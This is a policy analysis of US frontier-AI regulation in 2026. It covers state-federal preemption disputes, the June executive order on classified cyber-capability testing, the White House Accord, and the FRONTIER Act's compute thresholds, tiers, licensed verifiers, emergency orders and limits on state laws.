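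Winning the Colorado case would not have helped the Justice Department much against California's SB 53. The department argued that Colorado's law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies guard against unintentional racial or sexual disparities while exempting some efforts to increase diversity. SB 53 has no such provisions. A suit against it would need a different argument, such as that it compels speech or interferes with interstate commerce, and the Colorado case tested neither.

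On 5 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI) that absorbs the earlier task force and its work. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes a much broader body that will also coordinate criminal cases and deal with misuse of AI by foreign states. It can still coordinate civil suits, including suits against states.

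### Arguments over preemption

In the order, Trump mainly argued that fifty different sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. This argument has some force for AI law in general, since CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. It is much weaker for frontier-model laws, because few start-ups can afford 10^26 operations, the main duties begin at $500 million in revenue, and large developers can use one safety framework in all three states that have such laws.

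CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue, because Wagener expects businesses to adopt AI faster without state laws, which would make them more productive and increase taxable income. The size of each effect is based on CCIA's own assumptions, not an independent estimate. If preemption sped up adoption only half as much as he assumes, and revenue fell in proportion, the tax gain would be about $280 billion.

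The estimate also covers all state AI laws together, so it does not show how much preempting only the frontier-model laws would save. A bank or hospital that adopts a chatbot has no duties under SB 53. The law could slow adoption only indirectly, by delaying developers or raising their costs. Writing a safety framework costs very little compared with training a frontier model.

Trump also complained that state laws regulate beyond state borders, which is a better objection to frontier-model laws. A developer normally publishes one safety framework for the whole country, so California's legislature, which Utah residents don't elect, largely decides what the public in Utah can read about a model. But states often regulate companies from elsewhere that do business with their residents, and none of the three laws prevents a developer from releasing a model in another state.

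Utah's Senate president, Stuart Adams, argued that a patchwork of state laws could threaten national security during a global AI race. HB 286 did not restrict training, and it let companies redact anything necessary to protect national security, so his objection is weaker against this bill than it would be against a law that delayed training or exposed secrets.

The states' main reply is that Congress has not acted. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press report from November 2026, notes that Congress had still not regulated AI, though the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections might change that. Until Congress acts, preempting these laws would leave no binding rules on how developers manage catastrophic risks. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, opposed a three-year freeze on state AI laws in a draft House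 bill, warning that technology companies would use it in court to get state protections struck down.

Opponents also argue that the president cannot do this alone. Alan Butler, EPIC's president, wrote after the order that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws or ban state regulation of AI. He is right about the order itself. EPIC's claim that the FTC cannot preempt state law is too broad, because a final agency rule sometimes can. But the FTC had proposed only a policy statement.

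The two sides are closer on the need for a federal law than the fight over HB 286 suggests. Fiefia told Bloomberg Government that he supports a federal standard but that "silencing states is not the answer". Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, said in February that AI regulation should be left to the states. But by September he was calling on Congress for a national framework with whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports (Gehrke, 2026, *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*), both of which were in HB 286.

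## The June 2026 executive order: selecting models by tested capability

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which invites AI developers to let the federal government examine their most capable models before release. A model becomes a "covered frontier model" if it passes a threshold in classified government tests of its cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The order does not mention training compute. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a page of voluntary commitments with no threshold.

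### From Mythos to the signed order

Until the spring of 2026 the administration had mostly opposed safety rules for AI. Its position shifted after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the model found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws a program's makers do not yet know about, across major operating systems and web browsers. A criminal with such a model could break into computers before anyone had fixed the flaws. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos to roughly 50 organisations instead of releasing it to the public. It was expanding that group to 200 on the day Trump signed the order, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), which also names OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as a reason for the change in policy. Officials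 were worried about the models' performance at one task, and the order provides for testing models on that task.

The administration first considered stronger measures. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a plan to make the Pentagon test models used by federal, state and local governments. A day later, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware reported that an early draft of the order would have required a review of new models.

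By late May the White House had a voluntary version and had planned a signing event with industry executives for 21 May. Trump cancelled the event, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China (Fortune, 2026). He later signed the order without a ceremony.

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the withdrawn draft "nearly identical" to the signed text. The main reported difference is that the government's access to a model before release fell from 90 days to 30, which leaves its testers less time. In a post quoted by Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could fit a 30-day review into their other preparations without delaying a release.

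### How a model becomes covered

Section 3 of the order puts three departments in charge: the Treasury, the Department of War through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a process with the following steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities and determine the threshold at which a model is covered.
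2. A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model under development meets the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.
4. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

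Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as the period before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public.

The order does not specify what happens if the tests go badly. It gives no agency the power to delay or forbid a release. It also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a developer that disagrees with a designation cannot use the order to challenge it.

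The order classifies the benchmarking process, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is classified too. Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The public text does not define a covered frontier model, so a developer cannot tell whether its model is covered without asking. The 2023 order also defined the models it covered by their dangerous capabilities, but it used a threshold of 10^26 operations to determine which companies had to report.

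Giving the decision to the NSA made testing more secretive. Until then, the main federal tester was the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which examined models before release and told the public about their capabilities. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported in June that a White House directive had curbed the centre. The order gives only a consulting role to NIST, the Commerce standards institute that houses the centre.

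### "Voluntary" review in practice

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration soon contradicted this. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

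Legally, there was no contradiction. Section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under statutes, including export controls. The government could therefore restrict a model without relying on the order. The political criticism is still strong, because a company that had seen Anthropic's models become unavailable could hardly treat a government request as optional. Industry executives said bypassing the review would be risky, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, Wall Street Journal, 2026).

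Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, had reached the same conclusion as the Center for American Progress by the end of June. Two cases within a month, both before the agencies had finished the framework, are weak evidence of a permanent system, but they show that the administration was willing to use powers outside the order and that the leading developers gave way. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that government involvement in choosing partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict, having sued after the Defense Department labelled it a supply chain risk.

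### The unpublished framework

A White House official told Axios that the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials discussed the final version with those three companies and others, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The order does not classify the framework itself, but Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that only participating companies would receive the details. On 13 October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the government had not released the framework, and it apparently still had not by early December.

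The public knows about the framework's scope only from leaks. Ramkumar's sources said that it covers closed American models with "state-of-the-art" abilities in cybersecurity and hacking, as measured by benchmarks, and exempts American open-weight models. The sources expected Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to have models in scope, while SpaceX and Meta might not. They warned that developers and the White House could interpret "state-of-the-art" differently.

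The exemption for open-weight models weakens the main advantage of testing capability, which is that the government can identify dangerous models however they were built. An open-weight model that could find thousands of vulnerabilities would be at least as worrying as a closed one, because anyone could download it and remove its safeguards. *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, an AFP article in The Standard, suggested that the exemption was meant to help American companies compete with China. The Biden administration's export rule had also exempted open-weight models.

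There is little public evidence of how the process has worked. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even confirm that a review took place. In early September, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". No official list of covered frontier models has appeared, so it is unclear whether the NSA has designated Astra or any other model.

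### The White House Accord

The Accord of 29 September applies to the companies that signed it, which are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers of control: internal controls on areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; an internal team to check that those controls work; an external auditor; and a committee of the board.

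The companies met administration officials on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance.

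The Accord is broader than the June order because it covers biological and chemical dangers and includes Meta and Nvidia, whose open models the framework exempts. But its signatories face no legal penalty for breaking their promises, whereas California can fine a large developer that violates its own safety framework up to $1 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan had argued for a statute that would regulate large developers instead of models. Such a law would cover new companies once they met a criterion like yearly spending on AI, but the Accord would cover a company that reaches the frontier in 2027 only if it chose to sign. Microsoft attended the August meeting but is not a signatory.

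### Testing capability against counting operations

By the end of 2026 American policy therefore had three ways of choosing who should take precautions.

| | State frontier-model laws | June 2026 order | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What selects a model or company | More than 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Score in classified cyber tests | Signature |
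| Who applies the criterion first | Developer | NSA | Nobody needs to |
| When the developer can know | Usually before training | After tests on the model | On signing |
| Open-weight models | Covered | Exempt, according to press reports | Covered if a signatory makes them |
| Penalty | Yes | None in the order | None |

The best argument for a capability test is that it measures something close to the danger. Suppose a developer trains a closed model with 6 × 10^25 operations and it turns out to be exceptionally good at hacking. The NSA could designate it, but it would not be a frontier model in California, New York or Illinois. A second model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations but mediocre at hacking, would be a frontier model in all three states, though the NSA would have no reason to look at it. For cyberattack risk, the federal method classifies both models correctly, unlike the states'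 method, which misclassifies both.

That advantage extends only to the dangers the government tests for. The June order covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. Each additional danger would need its own tests and experts. A compute threshold does not depend on the type of danger, so it is crude, but it can cover a model with abilities nobody thought to test.

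A compute threshold can be applied earlier than a capability test, because a developer can compare a model's planned compute with 10^26 operations before training. By the time a benchmark can give a useful result, the developer already has weights that a thief could copy. The order lets developers consult the government about models still under development, but an unfinished model's score can rise later. Companies told Axios that they wanted to know early whether their models were likely to be covered, so that they could plan.

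#### How much a test can show

Testers can only report what they managed to get a model to do. If a model fails a hacking test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said the problem grows when testers move from single models to several models acting together.

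Estimates of training compute are uncertain too, but any analyst with the inputs can repeat the calculation, while nobody outside the government can repeat a test on a classified benchmark.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess this work. These centres have secure facilities and staff experienced in AI and cybersecurity, and they do not depend on developers for money. Using them would take extra time, which matters more with a 30-day limit than it would have with a 90-day one.

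The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A developer that knew them could train its model to score just below the threshold. A realistic test might also contain working attacks on real software, which criminals could use if the government published it. Neither reason applies to who must take part, how long a review lasts or what kinds of ability count. De Mooy points out that the US government has long published the thresholds in its export controls, such as the bit lengths of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She suggests a public screen based on compute or capability, with classified tests for the models it selects. This is close to Heim and Koessler's initial filter. A threshold such as 10^26 operations could serve as that screen, provided the government could also select a smaller model for testing if it had reason to suspect it.

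#### A threshold that moves

If the leaks are accurate, the standard for "state-of-the-art" ability would also rise as models improve, unlike a number in a statute. That is useful for examining each new frontier model. It is less suitable for finding dangerous models, because a model that was alarming in 2026 may no longer be state-of-the-art by 2028 and still be able to attack a hospital's computers.

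Sacks said that the framework should apply only to a "meaningful step-change" in cyber capability, not to "incremental version numbers". The order contains neither phrase. A rule that covered only step-changes would miss gradual progress. For example, suppose a model completes 40 of 100 hacking tasks, and three successive updates raise this to 50, 60 and 70. The last version completes 75% more tasks than the first, but no single update may look like a step-change. A fixed threshold of 65 tasks would cover the last version.

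### Why states cannot copy the federal test

States could adopt the 10^26-operation compute threshold because its definition fits in a sentence. Legislators in New York and Illinois needed no laboratory, security clearance or federal help to use it. State legislators are not allowed to see the order's capability benchmark, so they cannot copy it into their own laws.

A state could instead impose duties on the developer of any model the NSA designates as a covered frontier model, but this would work badly. State officials might not know which models the NSA had designated, and a court could hardly fine a developer without evidence of the designation. Federal review is voluntary, so a developer could avoid the state's duties by never submitting its models, which would also weaken the federal process. If the framework exempts open-weight models, the state law would too.

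A state that wrote its own test would have more control, but it would need expert testers and access to unreleased models. A benchmark written into a statute or regulation would also soon be out of date or easy to train for. SB 53 avoids these problems by letting each large developer set its own capability thresholds.

The June order is also of little use to California's Department of Technology in its yearly review of SB 53's definitions. The department probably has to consider the order only as federal guidance, and even that is difficult because the threshold is secret. The federal definition also fails SB 53's own criteria, since developers cannot apply it early and outsiders cannot verify it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that returns to training compute, would give states a definition they could use.

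The order mentions states only as users of AI. Section 2 directs CISA to help state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks, get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order does not preempt state law, so a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations can go through federal review and still need a transparency report under California's SB 53. If the NSA counts as an outside evaluator that a large developer must mention in that report, the developer may have to decide how much it can disclose about a classified test. SB 53 allows redactions for security, so the public version might contain very little about the test.

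## The FRONTIER Act: Congress takes up the threshold, 2026

On 4 June 2026, two days after President Trump signed the order on cyber testing, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of a federal law. Unlike the order, the draft selects models by training compute. On 23 July they introduced its part on frontier models as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 9925. The bill uses the states' threshold of 10^26 operations and many of their duties, and adds licensed verifiers and emergency orders. As introduced, it would also bar states from imposing most of the duties it copies. In November Trahan outlined a revision that would let stronger state laws stand, but Congress had passed neither version by early December.

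### From the 2024 Senate bill to the June draft

Members of Congress had borrowed from the 2023 executive order before. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024), from Mitt Romney and other senators, used the order's figures for computing clusters to define a "covered data center" and, like the order, covered only machines in one place.

By 2026 the order was no longer in effect, and three state legislatures had passed frontier-model laws. The June draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), follows those laws closely. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that analysts at the law firm DLA Piper also traced the draft's frontier provisions to California, New York and Illinois.

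The draft ran to 269 pages and also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a single bill that broad would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split it up. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the Science Committee. It had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

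The sponsors changed a good deal in the seven weeks between the two texts.

| | Discussion draft, 4 June | H.R. 9925, 23 July |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tier | More than 10^26 operations and $50 million in yearly revenue | More than 10^26 operations |
| Test for the main duties | Yearly revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending, over 36 months |
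| Who needs a licensed verifier | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | A new top tier of very large developers |
| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who may change the compute threshold | Congress, on yearly advice | A Commerce Department official, upwards only |
| Emergency orders | No section on them | Secretary of Commerce |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | None |
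| State laws displaced | Those specifically regulating the development of AI models | New duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting |
| Expiry | Three years for the transparency duties and preemption | None |

### The definition of a frontier model

The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other substantial modification". California's SB 53 has the same rule but refers to "material" modifications.

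The typeset pages of the copy that the sponsors released give the threshold as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations. This is clearly a typesetting error, because the plain text at the end of the same file and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan both give 10^26.

The bill has other drafting errors. It refers to its numbered definitions by letter, so a reader has to work out that "subsection (l)" means the twelfth definition. It also defines an affiliate as a company that controls, or is controlled by, another company "through an intermediary". The drafters surely meant to include direct ownership, but read literally, the definition excludes a subsidiary that its parent owns directly, so the parent's revenue and spending would not count towards the subsidiary's tier.

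The bill's definition of a frontier developer is closer to Illinois's than to California's. It covers an entity that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the bill. A company that trains another developer's published model past 10^26 operations could therefore find it harder to argue that its own share of the computing power was too small to count.

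### Tiers based on spending

Every company that has trained or begun training a frontier model is a frontier developer. It becomes a large frontier developer if, together with its affiliates, it has both had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a very large frontier developer, the figures are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A company's tier can change on the first day of any month.

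The bill counts training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation as AI development spending, regardless of how a company accounts for them. It doesn't explain how to divide the cost of a data centre that both trains models and serves customers, although the division could determine which tier many developers fall into.

The table applies the federal and Californian tests to three imaginary companies, each of which has trained a frontier model.

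| Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Under the FRONTIER Act | Under California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | $1.2 billion | Large | Lower tier |
| $1.8 billion, or $600 million a year | $600 million | Lowest tier | Large |
| $20 million | $5 billion | Lowest tier | Lower tier |

The federal test covers the well-funded start-up in the first row, which California's revenue test misses. It leaves out the company in the second row, which earns a lot but spends modestly on AI. Both laws put the company in the third row in the lowest tier, although it spends the most by far. That company might be spending investors' money on years of research before it sells anything, and the bill's revenue condition would exempt it from the main duties however large its models were. A test based on spending alone would not exempt it.

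A developer's tier under the FRONTIER Act depends only on computing power and money. Capability matters later, when the developer assesses its models. Saxena writes that the bill would set obligations "according to what a system can do", but that describes the June executive order better.

### What each tier must do

| Duty | Who has it | Nearest state precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Public report on each new or substantially modified frontier model | Every frontier developer | California |
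| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Every frontier developer | New York and Illinois |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large and very large developers | California |
| Summarise risks from internal use, normally every three months | Large and very large developers | California |
| File a disclosure statement and renew it every year | Large and very large developers | New York (renewed every two years), then Illinois (every year) |
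| Yearly independent audit of compliance with the framework | Large and very large developers | Illinois |
| Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier | Very large developers | None |

The bill is often stricter than the state laws. Under the state laws, each large developer decides what its safety framework requires, whereas under the bill a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements by regulation. A developer that redacts a public document would have to send the Under Secretary the full text, while in California it only has to keep the full text for five years.

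The FRONTIER Act would also make more incidents reportable. The three state laws require a report on stolen model weights only if the theft results in death or injury. The bill would require a report on any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control over the model. Its definition of catastrophic risk also adds cyber weapons to the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in the state definitions.

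The bill sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, similar to California's, but counts each day as a separate violation. A company that published its framework 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. The penalty also applies to frontier developers in the lowest tier, which face no fines in California.

The bill would let a company that deploys a model confidentially for security reasons postpone its public report until a wider release, as long as it gives the report to the Under Secretary by the time the confidential deployment begins. This provision would suit the limited releases that developers began making in 2026.

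#### Licensed verifiers

Large developers could pass their audit by following an undemanding framework, a weakness shared by the Illinois audit. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether their precautions are good enough.

Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Suppose a verifier measures both in dollars and finds a 1% chance that a model will cause $200 billion of damage, an expected loss of $2 billion. If the expected benefits are $50 billion, the model passes, even though many people would consider a 1% chance of such a disaster far too high. The standard doesn't limit the probability itself, unlike the kind of risk threshold that Koessler and colleagues describe.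 Verifiers must also estimate benefits, which are at least as speculative as the risks.

The verifier must report to the Under Secretary and the developer at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations, and the verifier has another seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

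The bill lists penalties for developers that fail to hire a verifier, give it access or respond to its report, but none for those that reject its recommendations. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model of verification, supports the bill but noticed the same problem. It wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

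Developers choose and hire their verifiers, which gives a verifier a reason to be lenient. The bill tries to counter this by requiring verifiers to be independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turn out to have inadequate precautions, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer ignored it. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that a competitive market of accountable verifiers will adapt faster than rules written into a statute. That is plausible for testing methods, which change quickly. But the bill also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Injured people could sue only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, so the bill relies mainly on the threat of losing the licence to keep verifiers strict.

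### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could order a frontier developer to suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". None of the three state laws includes such a power. New York's legislature passed a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk, but removed it in the 2026 rewrite.

The process would have four steps:

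1. The Secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings before then.
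4. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with new findings each time.

If the developer asks for a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, only five days remain to issue a final order. Without a renewal, the restriction can last up to 135 days. Except for constitutional claims, no court can review the restriction until the final order, so a developer could lose the use of its best model for six weeks before a judge considered whether the Secretary was right. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could be imprisoned for up to 10 years.

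The power may also be broader than its name suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of one of the listed harms. A risk can be present long before the harm is near, so on that reading the Secretary could act against a model that might help someone build a weapon two years from now. A court might instead take "imminent" to limit the power to urgent dangers.

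An order would automatically apply to fine-tuned and compressed versions of the model, and to any later model trained largely on its outputs, including by distillation. The bill sets no minimum compute for these derived models, so a developer ordered to suspend a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations could not avoid the order by distilling that model into one trained with 10^25. The Secretary could not use the power against an independently trained model below the threshold, such as one trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however dangerous it was.

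Section 8 would also bar federal officials, including the president, from using any other means to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue to stop an attempt. The clause would matter if the government again used export controls against a developer's models, as it did against Anthropic's in June 2026. But it covers only actions based in substantial part on imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could still use export controls for another reason, such as keeping a technology from China.

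### A threshold that can only go up

Section 3(f) lets the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold and the revenue and spending figures by regulation, but the bill gives no power to lower them. The Under Secretary must review the figures at least every two years and publish the reasons for any decision. A change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

The instructions for setting thresholds can conflict with that limit. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level best suited to covering the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excluding those that don't, taking into account factors that include progress in algorithmic efficiency. If that progress made models at 5 × 10^25 operations dangerous, the instructions would call for a lower threshold, but the Under Secretary could not lower it from 10^26 unless Congress passed a new law.

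Trahan's office describes the power as "calibrated to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk", but raising a threshold can only remove developers from coverage.

Without the limit, an agency might gradually lower the figure and extend a law about catastrophes to ordinary software companies, and developers below the threshold could not be sure of staying exempt. A fixed threshold also covers more models every year, some of which may be harmless. But the drafters could have addressed these concerns while still allowing reductions, for example by setting a minimum of 10^25 or requiring Congress to approve each reduction. Under the June draft, officials would have advised Congress on the definitions every year and could have recommended changes in either direction.

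A higher federal threshold could also affect California, because SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend definitions that match federal ones. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27, the department would have to recommend the same figure unless it concluded that doing so would defeat SB 53's purposes.

### The bar on state duties

Section 9, as introduced, forbids states to "adopt or enforce" any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

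- disclosing how they manage catastrophic risks, or the results of tests for them;
- outside audits, assessments or verification of that work;
- reporting safety and security incidents to the government.

These are the main subjects of the three state laws. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause is "aimed at". The word "new" makes the text less clear. California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new because the law has been in force since January 2026. A company opposing California would reply that the clause forbids enforcing laws as well as adopting them, which would make little sense if every existing law survived. The sponsors' summary supports the company, but courts give more weight to a statute's text.

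The summary's defense of the clause is that it would preempt state law only on subjects the federal law would regulate. The bill would preempt less than the June draft, which would have displaced state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. According to Trahan's office, the draft would have reached California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. AB 2013 would probably survive Section 9, which covers disclosures about training only when they relate to catastrophic risk.

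Federal duties begin above 10^26 operations, but section 9 protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, whatever its size. Suppose a state wanted incident reports from the developer of a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations. The federal law would not require any, and section 9 would stop the state from requiring them. This gap would widen each time the Under Secretary raised the threshold.

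A state might be able to avoid this for transparency and audits. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, so the state could argue that section 9 doesn't cover danger from a smaller model. That argument is weaker under the incident clause because it refers to safety incidents involving any "AI model".

Section 9 also lists powers that the states would keep. They could still:

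- apply general laws that do not target AI developers;
- regulate the companies and people who use AI, if this imposes no duties on how developers build, test or release models;
- protect minors from harm caused by AI systems;
- set rules for their own governments' purchase and use of AI.

The exception for minors would probably have saved the child protection plan in Utah's HB 286, but not its public safety plan. California's whistleblower protections would probably also survive, since they are outside the three areas. That matters because the FRONTIER Act dropped the whistleblower section that was in the June draft. A large state could use the exception for purchasing to buy chatbots only from companies that publish more than federal law requires.

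Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and audit results. They could also sue for the federal penalties, but a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put the state's suit on hold.

Preemption had been the most disputed part of the June draft. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, rejecting "any attempt to tie the hands of states" in protecting workers. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said state lawmakers had been a backstop while Congress stalled. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who later co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, answered that fifty different laws could make the United States fall behind China. Hendrix reports that the co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including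 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had led the House's AI task force with Obernolte, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

Carson's point applies more strongly to the FRONTIER Act in one way, even though the bill's preemption is narrower than the draft's. The draft's restriction on states would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it. The bill's restriction has no end date, so if the federal rules became outdated, states could not act until Congress did.

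### An office with many tasks

Replacing state laws with a federal one makes sense only if a federal agency can carry it out. A post on the forum LessWrong, *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, objects that the bill gives the Under Secretary a long list of tasks but does little to set up the office. The bill creates the position in a single definition, under which the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary.

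The objection is well founded. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to issue rules on safety frameworks, the licensing of verifiers, and which changes to a model or framework count as significant. By the same deadline, the office would also need secure systems for receiving reports. In 2024 an existing Commerce Department bureau proposed a much simpler reporting rule for large models and had not finished it four months later.

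The June draft gave these tasks to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) notes that the center would have received $300 million over three years. The FRONTIER Act authorises no such sum and only lets the Under Secretary charge large developers for the cost of registering them.

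Delay would affect the tiers differently. Large developers would have to publish their frameworks within a year in any case. Very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed one with room for new clients, so a slow or understaffed office could postpone that duty indefinitely. However, Section 9 would bar state audit requirements as soon as the bill became law, even if no federal verifier existed.

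### The November revision and the next Congress

On 19 November, according to Broadband Breakfast, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that changes section 9 to floor preemption. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

The federal 72-hour deadline for incident reports would displace California's 15-day deadline because it is stricter. A state could require frameworks from developers of models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, which would extend coverage to models below the federal threshold. If the Under Secretary raised that threshold, states could keep theirs at 10^26.

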